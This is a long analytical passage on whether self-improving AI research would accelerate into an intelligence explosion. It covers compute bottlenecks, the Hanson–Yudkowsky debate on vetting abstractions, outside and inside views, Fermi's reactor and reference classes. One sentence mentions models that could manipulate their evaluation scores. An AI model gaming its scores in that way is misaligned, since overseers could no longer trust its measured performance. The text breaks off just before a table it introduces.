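AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the hardware stays the same, they will have many more ideas to test but no more computing power. Whether this stops the acceleration depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily computing power and labor can replace each other. If computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, companies will use about σ percent more of it per worker. The table shows how much research effort increases when labor grows and computing power stays fixed, assuming both start out equally important.

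| Increase in labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 10 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1 million times | 2 times | 24 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When σ is below 1, research effort can't pass a fixed limit, so progress must eventually slow as ideas get harder to find, unless φ is above 1. But the limit may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) discusses the case where σ is 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labor would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

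Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared the computing power each company used per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages. As computing power became much cheaper, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that labor could easily replace computing power.

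They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the best current models. Those models had grown so much that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

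The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. They consist of only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, which fixes the ratio that the second version depends on. Experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent, according to a later estimate. An error in the assumed ratio could bias σ if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

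Even when σ is exactly 1, fixed computing power makes acceleration much less likely, because labor provides only part of the research effort. The condition becomes

(1 − γ)λ + φ > 1

where γ is computing power's share of research spending. If γ is two-thirds, λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, the left side is 0.7 and progress slows down, although the same λ and φ produced acceleration before. Ho and Whitfill find that a share of this size divides all their estimates of r by three, which puts them below 1.

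The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, the two inputs grow in proportion, so the value of σ makes no difference and the original condition, λ + φ above 1, applies again. The reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models. Companies would use the same efficiency gains to make those models more powerful, so they could run no more experiments of that size than before.

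Eth and Davidson argue that smaller experiments could be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI systems doing research could also find mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on methods that need little computing power.

On the other hand, some algorithms may be useful only at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that this describes much past progress, and give an extreme example:

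capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further doesn't increase capability until the company has more computing power.

Training a new model can also take months, which limits how often AI systems can build successors. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to save time. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. This would delay an explosion but not necessarily prevent it, and the next model would be less powerful than one that used the whole gain.

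### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models treat an improvement in the quality of AI as equivalent to an increase in its quantity, which leaves Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's model largely unanswered. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would probably achieve little. Tadepalli similarly finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models.

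He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it achieves on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest of the research, while if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, and both values must be above 1 for acceleration to continue.

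Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. He used the spread of task lengths to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. If people were doing 40 percent of the work, for example, they would do 16 percent after one doubling. This gave an r of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

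When Tadepalli varied his assumptions at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. He cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Both conditions held in 85 percent of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of it could still prevent an explosion when both conditions hold.

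Separating the two kinds of progress answers only part of Yudkowsky's objection, because within each task Tadepalli still treats better work as equivalent to more work.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, so they don't need to specify how intelligence turns into research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Taking r to be about 1 and using historical data on how efficiency affects the score, they calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

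They then compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity benefit was close to zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points averages 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold. The true average may be lower still, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains and engineering is only part of research.

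But an average can hide a rising trend. If the first eight points had each added only 1 percent, the last eight would have added about 18 percent each, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing. They have almost no direct evidence of its size, because studies of how much AI speeds up work don't report capability gains in a form that fits this calculation.

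Even if AI passes the threshold, acceleration may be temporary. AI could quickly improve the parts of its software that are easy to test while the rest hardly changes. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program already running at half its maximum efficiency can improve at most twofold, however many AI researchers work on it.

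## The rule that abstractions be tested on familiar cases first

Most models of AI systems that do AI research take their equations from models of economies in which people do the research. Hanson defended this kind of borrowing with a rule he called "test near, apply far", under which people should test new abstractions on familiar cases and rely on the ones that pass for unfamiliar cases. He set out the rule in a December 2008 post, included in his book with Yudkowsky, and then used it to argue that nobody should yet trust Yudkowsky's abstractions as a guide to AI.

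### Why familiar cases come first

Hanson wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things," where "far" means cases we know little about. He argued that new theories and abstractions are easy to make up, but few give useful insight. Finding the useful ones takes evidence, and there is much more evidence about familiar cases. In unfamiliar cases, a bad idea can survive because nobody knows enough to expose it.

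One of Hanson's examples was prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Companies often asked him whether such markets could forecast topics in the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them against other forecasting methods on topics that produce many similar forecasts within a short time. Similarly, if someone proposed that a new kind of matter fills the vast voids in the distant universe, Hanson would have little confidence in the theory until someone had found or made some of that matter nearby.

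The number of familiar cases matters because an unsound abstraction can fit a few of them by luck. Suppose people invent 1,000 abstractions, of which 10 are sound. The sound ones fit every familiar case, and each of the others has an even chance of fitting any particular case. After two cases, about 248 unsound abstractions remain along with the 10 sound ones, so an abstraction that fits both cases has only a 4 percent chance of being sound. After ten cases, about one unsound abstraction remains, and the chance rises to 91 percent.

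Hanson asked only that people "vet" abstractions by comparing them with data and with one another. He complained that Yudkowsky kept talking about "verifying" them, which Hanson considered a much higher standard.

### Tests for a particular purpose

Hanson's point that an abstraction is good or bad only for a particular purpose also limits what a test can show. In his example of a hammer, its length and conductivity matter for judging whether it is dangerous to hold up in a lightning storm. Predicting who will be holding it requires knowing who owns it and whom the owner knows. When powered hammers will replace it depends on the cost and weight of the two tools and the effort each requires. Even many tests of how hard hammers strike would not help predict when people would stop using them.

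Likewise, economists' success in explaining growth supports using their concepts for AI only if the question about AI is mainly about growth, as Hanson believed it was. Yudkowsky thought the hammer was a poor example for Hanson's purposes, because each item on the list is about the hammer itself, while Hanson's forecast depends on grouping AI with farming and industry.

In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson argues that educated people trust abstractions too much, because they gain more status by understanding and repeating what they learned at school than by noticing when it doesn't apply. New graduates overestimate how productive their abstractions will make them. A few years later they are far more productive, but mainly because of the details they learned at work. Hanson thinks academics at least challenge new abstractions, whereas educated people outside universities often introduce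 them in conversation with less testing. He calls this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

The essay suggests vetting an abstraction by checking its claims against examples, comparing it with related abstractions, or checking that it respects any symmetries it should have. Researchers have since done some of this for optimization power. They have checked whether versions based on utilities depend on where the utility scale's zero is set, and have compared similar measures with data from language models.

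Hanson adds that "there is no general answer" to how people should vet abstractions, since each academic field has its own tests. One reader objected that respected scholars ran medicine before the 20th century and physics before the 17th, and got most things wrong. The reader thought only experiments and mathematical proofs had corrected their errors. This matters for Hanson's case because he often cites how many researchers have used an abstraction, which is good evidence only if they would have noticed when it failed.

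### An observer before humans

Yudkowsky tested the rule on a past case, the arrival of human intelligence. He asked how Hanson would have wanted to handle it using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson replied that it was very hard to say what other evidence an observer at the time would have had. He granted that some observers might not have had enough "to do a decent job".

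The origin of life raises the same problem. Yudkowsky imagined a spirit that had watched the universe for nine billion years before life began. Until then, the chance of seeing a thing depended on how likely it was to form and how long it lasted. Stars that burned longer did not pass this trait on to other stars. Then a molecule formed that could copy itself. If the chance of finding this molecule had been 10⁻³⁰, making 10¹⁰ copies would have raised it to 10⁻²⁰. More importantly, some copies contained errors, and a few of those copied themselves better than the original. No abstraction based on the earlier history of stars would have led the spirit to expect birds.

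These cases show that a person can follow Hanson's rule and still miss the most important event in history, but not that breaking the rule would have worked better. A spirit willing to accept untested ideas could have imagined thousands of possible futures, with no good reason to choose the one that contained birds. Yudkowsky admitted that, in the spirit's place, he might have expected the molecule to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

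He did suggest that the spirit could have done better by reasoning from atoms. Atoms in a living thing behave like atoms anywhere else, so a spirit that understood them could in principle have worked out what a new arrangement would do. This is consistent with Hanson's rule, because the spirit could have tested its theory of atoms on familiar substances. The same approach is difficult for AI because nobody has a theory of the parts of a mind that is anywhere near as reliable as the theory of atoms.

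### Three readings of Moore's law

Yudkowsky's main objection was that past data usually fit more than one abstraction. He gave the example of Moore's law, which could describe how computing power grows with time, what companies get for exponentially growing investment with diminishing returns, or what human researchers thinking at a certain speed can achieve.

All three readings fit the same history, because time, investment and research effort rose together. But they lead to different predictions if the researchers are computer programs. The table assumes that chips have been doubling every two years and that researchers suddenly think 100 times as fast.

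| What progress depends on | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|
| The passage of time | 2 years |
| Investment | 2 years, if spending keeps growing as before |
| Researchers' thinking | About a week, if the doubling takes as much thought as the last |

Yudkowsky asked Hanson to imagine that computers had become able to run a human-level researcher at normal speed in 1970. If progress depends only on time, with speed doubling every two years, the computers of 1974 would have been four times as fast as those of 1970. If each doubling instead takes two years of the researchers' own thinking time, each would take half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series, and speed would in theory have become infinite by 1974.

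He acknowledged that the third reading is hard to verify, since nobody has watched a chimpanzee try to do chip research. But he thought it would be absurd if researchers whose minds had run on the latest chips for fifty years had made exactly the same progress as humans did. The later finding that sustaining Moore's law came to take 18 times as many researchers rules out the simplest form of this reading, in which every doubling takes the same amount of research. It is not direct evidence about faster researchers.

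Even after choosing an abstraction, a forecaster may not know how to apply it. Yudkowsky's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used Moore's law to estimate when AI would arrive. Moravec wrote at length about how much computing power the brain uses, but much less about whether an AI would need the same amount, or whether it would appear as soon as one supercomputer was large enough. By his calculations, AI should have existed by about 2008. Supercomputers that year were larger than he had expected, but AI had not arrived.

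Underconstraint is a more serious problem for Hanson's rule than the example of the observer before humans, because more testing may not help. In every familiar case, people did the research at about the same speed, so no number of such cases can separate abstractions that differ only in what they predict when that speed changes. Recombinant growth, in which people find new ideas by combining old ones, has the same weakness.

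Hanson replied that "there is no free lunch in vetting", meaning that a lack of good tests is no reason to trust an untested abstraction. This is true, but it applies equally to a tested abstraction when it is used on cases where it hasn't been tested. Yudkowsky wrote that there was also "no free lunch in futurism", and that no simple rule would ensure that a person's preferred abstractions won.

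### How much a standard model can change

When Yudkowsky asked which abstractions could answer his question about 1970, Hanson pointed to his own 1998 paper on growth with machine workers. He called it an early and crude attempt at the kind of approach he found promising. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it didn't even mention minds faster than human ones. It also added machine workers to an economic model built for people. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take before it became "unvetted", and whether Hanson would equally accept a model of faster researchers that made no more changes than Hanson's did.

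Hanson explained that economists' simplest models treat labor as a single quantity, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky answered that these aren't interchangeable, since nine women can't have a baby in one month. A hundred times as much computing power could run a hundred times as many researchers, or the same number a hundred times as fast. The AI's owners would choose whichever worked better, so the effect would be at least as large as if time sped up a hundredfold.

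In the idea production function with λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers find only ten times as many ideas a year. The original number of researchers thinking a hundred times as fast could find up to a hundred times as many, although any experiments that took a fixed time would slow them down. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number.

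Hanson didn't say how many changes were too many. Yudkowsky worried that, without a stated limit, people would call a model unvetted only when they disliked its conclusions. The concern is fair, because few other researchers had used the growth modes behind Hanson's own forecast.

Hanson answered more fully in 2013, writing that a new problem may require some new concepts, but that this "is hardly the same as largely ignoring old concepts". He preferred abstractions that a substantial community had found useful for related problems. For AI growth, he thought most of them should come from economics, at least until people had seen AI systems substantially improve themselves. This standard requires judging which problems are related, rather than counting assumptions, and he and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which problems are related.

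Wide use does not always show that an abstraction is reliable, either. Yudkowsky mentioned the financial models of the time, which did not allow for a fall in house prices. Their users could also say the models were standard in the industry.

### Rough claims and numerical forecasts

Yudkowsky also argued that the amount of testing an abstraction needs depends on "how much stress" people put on it. Forecasting that the next period of growth will be exponential, and putting limits on its doubling time, requires a theory that fits the data closely. A rougher theory is enough to predict that nobody will find fossil rabbits from the Precambrian, the period before most animal groups appeared. He considered his own prediction, that AI would not improve at a pace people could comfortably follow, one of the easy questions.

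The general point is correct, and it counts against Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every week to month. A prediction that excludes half of the possibilities needs less support than one that excludes all but a thousandth of them.

The rabbit example helps Yudkowsky less than he thought. The prediction about rabbits is rough, but it is safe mainly because biologists have compared the theory of evolution with an enormous number of fossils. Yudkowsky's prediction about AI is safe only if a moderate pace takes up a very small share of the possibilities. He inferred that it does from his account of how optimization processes change, which nobody had tested in this way. His prediction therefore depends heavily on an untested theory, even though it is vague about numbers.

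### The demand for advance predictions

In a text conversation in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo put a similar challenge to Yudkowsky about expected utility theory rather than optimization power. The theory describes an agent that chooses between plans by weighing how much it values each possible outcome and how likely that outcome is. Yudkowsky believed that an AI able to solve many new kinds of problem would tend to plan in roughly this way, and this belief was part of his case that advanced AI would be very dangerous.

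Ngo asked which successful predictions supported the theory. Yudkowsky first offered the Apollo program. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, yet people used them to reach the moon. He took this as a sign that the pattern behind planning is simple and carries over to new problems. Ngo answered that he wanted predictions, not general evidence. Yudkowsky said there were few new predictions, because people had already noticed most of what the theory implies. For example, it predicts that someone barred by a regulation from making money in one way will look for another.

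He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which explains human behavior by its effects on reproduction. It predicts that people will enjoy sex. Critics dismiss this prediction as common sense, although other theories of the mind don't specifically imply it. Ngo accepted the example but noted that evolutionary theory had also led to many new predictions. He found it strange that a theory could support such strong claims about future AI but reveal nothing new that people could check now. He argued that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

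Yudkowsky replied that there were only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans. He said people could either reason carefully from those two or profess modesty while relying on some other theory they didn't state. Ngo thought having only two examples made the lack of successful predictions more worrying. Yudkowsky agreed that he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, and said he would speak with far more confidence if he had one. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who still has to work out which way is north but should not walk as confidently as a person with a map.

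Ngo was right that two examples everyone already knows can't eliminate many rival theories, as the calculation with 1,000 abstractions shows. Yudkowsky was also right that people still have to make forecasts, and that his critics' forecasts depend on theories too. But he was more confident in his conclusions than the comparison with the forest suggests. Earlier in the conversation, he put the chance that some unexpected development would save humanity below 10 percent, partly because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

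In the comments, a reader proposed an advance prediction about bacteria. If a cell can turn substance A into B and B back into A, and both reactions use energy, running both at once would waste energy, so the cell should suppress one. More generally, it should be possible to assign a value to every substance, including energy carriers, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose products are worth less than its ingredients. No set of values would permit both reactions in the example, because B would have to be worth at least as much as A plus the energy, and A at least as much as B plus the energy.

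Another reader worried that no result could count against the prediction, because its author expected apparent exceptions to have a hidden use. The author answered that it would count heavily against the theory if biologists examined an exception and found no such use. This is the kind of nearby test that Hanson recommends. Even a clear success would mainly show that natural selection makes cells economical, which is only distantly related to how an AI would plan.

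In a later conversation, Ngo returned to predictions and asked whether Yudkowsky had made any between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, "not especially that come to mind". He added that his view of the future didn't imply that he should know such things, except in rare cases.

### How far a tested abstraction extends

In the calculation with 1,000 abstractions, about 11 survive ten familiar cases. The tests eliminate almost all of the unsound ones, but they don't show which survivors will still hold when AI systems do the research. For instance, the formula for best-of-n selection passed its tests, but its authors doubted that it would hold for models that can manipulate their scores.

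Hanson argued in his 2013 answer that the lessons of past growth apply to AI. He accepted that AI systems' ability to redesign their own minds would be a new factor. But dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had greatly and lastingly accelerated only three times. He concluded that one more factor was unlikely to cause a sudden takeover, unless the concepts people use to explain growth gave reason to think it was unusually powerful. The argument is a reasonable starting point, but that exception leaves the main dispute open, because Yudkowsky thought this factor was unusually powerful.

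An abstraction can also be correct but matter less than expected. Ngo told Yudkowsky in 2021 that his early writing had relied too much on recursive self-improvement, since AI had become much more capable without it. Yudkowsky replied that the abstraction had not failed, but that companies had made progress in a way it did not address, by using far more computing power. He still expected self-improvement to matter once AI was sufficiently advanced.

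Ngo answered that a forecast based on one abstraction also assumes that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. If that assumption is false, the argument fails. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that forecasters should learn to state the assumption aloud. Testing an abstraction on familiar cases can't establish this assumption, because the assumption concerns everything the abstraction leaves out.

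## Reasoning from past patterns and from underlying causes

Hanson based his forecast on earlier transitions, such as those to farming and industry, while Yudkowsky reasoned about what would change once an AI could redesign itself. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between the outside view, which predicts a result from similar past cases and ignores whatever seems special about the new one, and the inside view, which predicts it from the details of the case and how they fit together.

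### The record of detailed forecasts

Outside views are much better at predicting when people will finish some everyday tasks. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who first planned where, when and how they would shop expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed plans made the forecasts worse. In another example, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had in the past.

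A reader of the same post mentioned the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally predicted political events better than experts did. Experts who reasoned from a single ideology did particularly badly.

Yudkowsky also quotes a June 2008 post in which Hanson argued that people forget how quickly errors accumulate in detailed reasoning. For example, if a forecast depends on five independent steps that are each 80 percent likely to be correct, the chance that all five are correct is 33 percent.

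Yudkowsky describes two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates, from other people's deaths or from the poison's chemistry. The two predictions ordinarily agree, but the chemistry, which gives an inside view, can improve the prediction when circumstances change. If a machine could breathe for Socrates until the poison wore off, someone reasoning only from past deaths would still expect him to die, even though he might live because hemlock kills by paralyzing the muscles used for breathing.

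A reader of *Whence Your Abstractions?* complained that the example favors causal reasoning because the person who uses it has far more education. Another reader asked how much Yudkowsky thought he knew about the mechanics of AI. The second question is harder for him to answer, because chemists understand poisons much better than anyone understands minds.

### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, recommends different methods for different problems. Engineers can use a full inside view when they can predict each part precisely, such as the path of a moon rocket before its first launch. The outside view works better for projects that resemble many earlier ones, but he expects it to fail too if the underlying causes have changed. In that case he recommends a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only when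 the arguments strongly favor one side. For instance, he was willing to say that engineers who thought a million times faster would speed up technological progress, but not by how much.

Yudkowsky worries about extending a trend when its causes change and the trend doesn't describe them. In 2008, he wouldn't have bet against Moore's law continuing to 2015, because people would still be designing the chips. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended it to the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. When Yudkowsky asked him about this, Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. He also suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the machines' ability to improve them.

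Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. A mind a million times as fast as a human one could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He doubted that such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips.

In the comments on *The Weak Inside View*, a reader replied that computers were already doing more of the design work for each generation of chips, yet this had only kept the doubling time about the same. The reader added that people who had bet on faster or slower progress than the graph showed had usually failed. Yudkowsky answered that, on this view, machines would do the equivalent of at least ten million years of human thinking and make computers only a hundred times faster. He didn't know how to take the disagreement further.

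The reader's example shows that a causal argument can correctly identify one effect but miss another that cancels it. The example is weaker evidence about fully automated research, because people still did much of the thinking when they designed chips with computers.

Another reader objected that nobody can refute a prediction that has no date. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't produce a date he didn't know. He also wondered whether trends or weak inside views had done better in past cases where the two conflicted, but he couldn't think of such a case.

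### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky discussed such a case from economics in his 2013 report. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relation known as the Phillips curve. Governments therefore seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But when the US Federal Reserve tried this, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. By the 1970s, the country had both high inflation and high unemployment.

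In a simplified example, prices rise by 5 percent a year and wages by only 2 percent. Labor becomes cheaper relative to what companies sell, so they hire more people. Once workers expect 5 percent inflation, they demand larger raises, and companies lose their reason to hire. Inflation remains high while unemployment returns to its earlier level. In the late 1960s, the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps used reasoning of this kind to predict that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last. Their prediction is a good example of a weak inside view that succeeded.

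In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation found in past data can fail when a new policy changes the behavior that produced it. This argument is now called the Lucas critique. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists should therefore model things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists say that models built this way have "microfoundations".

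Yudkowsky applied the critique to economic growth. Past growth curves describe what nearly constant human brains can achieve. An AI could enlarge its mind, speed it up or rewrite its basic procedures, so he expected its progress to rise above those curves. He thought Hanson's estimates were much too low.

Responding to a draft of the report, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible, since every model leaves out important factors. Yudkowsky agreed but thought these particular omissions biased the result in a predictable direction.

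The Lucas critique is a reason to distrust the old curve, but it doesn't establish whether progress will be faster or slower than the curve predicts. To conclude that it will be faster, Yudkowsky must also claim that better thinking will speed up research and that no slower process will then hold it back. The critique also applies less neatly to Hanson's growth modes than to Moore's law, because one of his transitions, the arrival of humans, did involve a change in brains.

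### Fermi's pile

The Chicago reactor that Yudkowsky used to illustrate k is also his main example of causal knowledge outperforming extrapolation. Enrico Fermi's team built it by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that the pile could sustain a chain reaction once it had between 56 and 57 layers. Rods covered with neutron-absorbing cadmium kept the reaction from starting while the team added the 57th layer.

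On December 2, 1942, the team pulled out the last rod six inches at a time. After each step, the number of neutrons rose and then leveled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the number would keep climbing. It rose about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes before the team shut the reactor down.

The earlier pauses and the final climb have the same explanation. If each neutron produces k new ones on average and k is below 1, a stray neutron starts a chain that contains, in total,

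1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons

This comes to 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so the number in the pile levels off higher each time k rises. Once k passes 1, the sum has no limit and the number keeps growing. Someone who looked only at the recorder would have seen the line level off after every earlier step and might have expected it to do so again.

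The recorder would also have given little warning of a much greater danger. The pile's k was just above 1 only because of the delayed neutrons, which were about 0.6 percent of the total. Counting only the neutrons released immediately, k was 0.9946. Raising k by about another half a percent would have let the reaction grow without the delayed neutrons, and therefore far faster.

Fermi also extrapolated, but he used physics to choose what to extrapolate. As the pile grew, he divided the square of its radius by the measured radioactivity. This ratio would fall to 0 when the pile could sustain a chain reaction. It was 390 at the 15th layer and 149 at the 36th. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the project, such measurements made it possible to predict the critical point.

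Fermi's understanding came from many tests on smaller piles. Two at Columbia University reached a k of 0.87 and then 0.918, and his colleagues built 16 more in Chicago that fall. Even so, according to the government's account, the values of k calculated from earlier experiments were too low, and the pile became critical at a smaller size than planned. An error in that direction was dangerous, but the team caught it because it kept measuring. Fermi had done roughly what Hanson recommends, which is to test concepts on familiar cases before relying on them in a new one.

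Nobody has measured the parts of a mind in this way. Yudkowsky concedes that researchers don't understand well how hard it is to improve an AI by adding resources or changing its algorithms, so they shouldn't expect predictions as exact as Fermi's. He hoped only to answer rougher questions, such as whether k, the return on reinvested improvements, would be above 1 for a self-improving AI. He also says he isn't arguing that AI resembles uranium. The pile illustrates the value of a tested causal theory, which Yudkowsky didn't have for AI.

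### Choosing the past cases

Forecasting from past cases also requires judgment, because the forecaster has to choose which cases to use. People have proposed very different precedents for self-improving AI.

| Past cases | Proposed by | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, industry and other growth modes | Hanson | The economy doubles every week to month |
| Moore's law | Kurzweil | Computing power keeps doubling at its usual pace |
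| The origin of life and the start of human design | Yudkowsky, if he had to choose | Far greater change than an ordinary trend would suggest |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | A writer on the forum Less Wrong | Nothing of the kind happens, because such beliefs have always been wrong |

In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He thought Hanson's June 2008 post had used the outside view to discourage further discussion. Hanson replied that he had kept engaging with the details. He held that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the main question is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are.

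Philosophers had long called this difficulty the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach discussed it in 1949, and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only those based on frequencies. Suppose 20 percent of a city's building projects finish on time, but 70 percent of one contractor's projects do and only 5 percent of tunnel projects do. These figures don't determine the chance that the contractor will finish a tunnel project on time. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For an AI that takes over the work of improving AI, the narrowest class has no completed cases.

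*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem when people make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. For example, if two models estimate different risks for thousands of patients, researchers can compare both sets of estimates with what happens to the patients. They can't do this for the arrival of self-improving AI, because it is a single event.

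Yudkowsky suggests using an outside view only when the new case resembles the old ones at least as much as they resemble one another. A student's next essay passes this test when compared with the student's earlier ones. Yudkowsky thinks AI fails it, but Hanson's past cases are very different from one another, ranging from the growth of animal brains to modern industry. Judging whether AI differs from them even more than they differ from one another requires deciding which differences matter.

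Yudkowsky would rather look for a causal model that fits many kinds of past data. In chess, for example, multiplying a program's computing power by a fixed factor raises its rating by a roughly constant amount. Improving the program itself can have a much larger effect. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Better hardware and better software bring different returns, so a forecaster who treated either pattern as the general law of progress would go wrong.

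### Green emeralds and human research

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that even a perfectly regular record doesn't determine what to expect next. He invented the word "grue" for green things first examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before then. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue.

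Goodman pointed out that people can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He argued that people should instead prefer terms they have often used in successful predictions, which favors "green" over "grue". This is close to Hanson's preference for abstractions that many researchers have found useful.

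Goodman's answer works less well for the dispute over AI. One reading of Moore's law ties progress to calendar time, and another ties it to researchers' thinking. Both fit the steady doubling so far, as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds seen so far, but their predictions differ once machines do the research. Both readings use familiar terms, since people often predict from calendar time but also expect a larger or faster crew to finish a building sooner. Past use therefore doesn't settle which reading to extend.

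*Across the Boundaries*, a 2008 book by another philosopher, Daniel Steel, considers how researchers can apply what they learn about one system to another. Toxicologists, for example, test chemicals on animals to learn about their effects on people. This seems circular, since toxicologists would already have to know the effects on people to be sure that the animals were a good guide. Steel answers that the mechanisms in animals and people need to match only where a difference would affect the result.

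One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. Both animals convert it into a harmful compound, but mice neutralize the compound much more effectively. Toxicologists can decide which animal is the better guide to humans by examining how well people neutralize the compound, without comparing every organ. They can sometimes save more work by checking only a late step, because any important difference earlier in the process should show up there.

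Steel's method could help make the disagreement about AI more specific. AI systems differ from human researchers in many ways, but only the differences that affect the pace of progress matter here. If research depends mainly on experiments that take the same time whoever designs them, faster thinking will change little and past growth may be a reasonable guide, but past growth may be very misleading if research depends mainly on thinking. Researchers can study which is closer to the truth. However, a more capable AI might find ways to avoid slow experiments, so a limit that holds for one system might not hold for its successors.

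### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky also tried to make forecasts that need very little causal knowledge. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he describes an "antiprediction" as a claim that sounds bold only because people give too much weight to a small set of possibilities. His example is a man who thought his chance of winning a lottery was fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. Telling him he won't win may sound like a specific prediction, but it only requires spreading the probability evenly over millions of combinations. Yudkowsky thought the prediction that aliens won't have human bodies or a sense of humor was similar.

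His argument that an AI's rapid improvement is unlikely to take between a week and a century is also an antiprediction. He saw nothing special about that range on a scale from the Planck time, the shortest meaningful time in physics, to the age of the universe. He reasoned that an AI that took more than a century would lose to a faster one, so the outcome that mattered was improvement in less than a week.

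The conclusion depends on how probability is spread over the possible times. The table shows the probability of a time between a week and a century under several assumptions about that spread. "Equal weight per factor of ten" means that one to ten days is as likely as ten to a hundred days.

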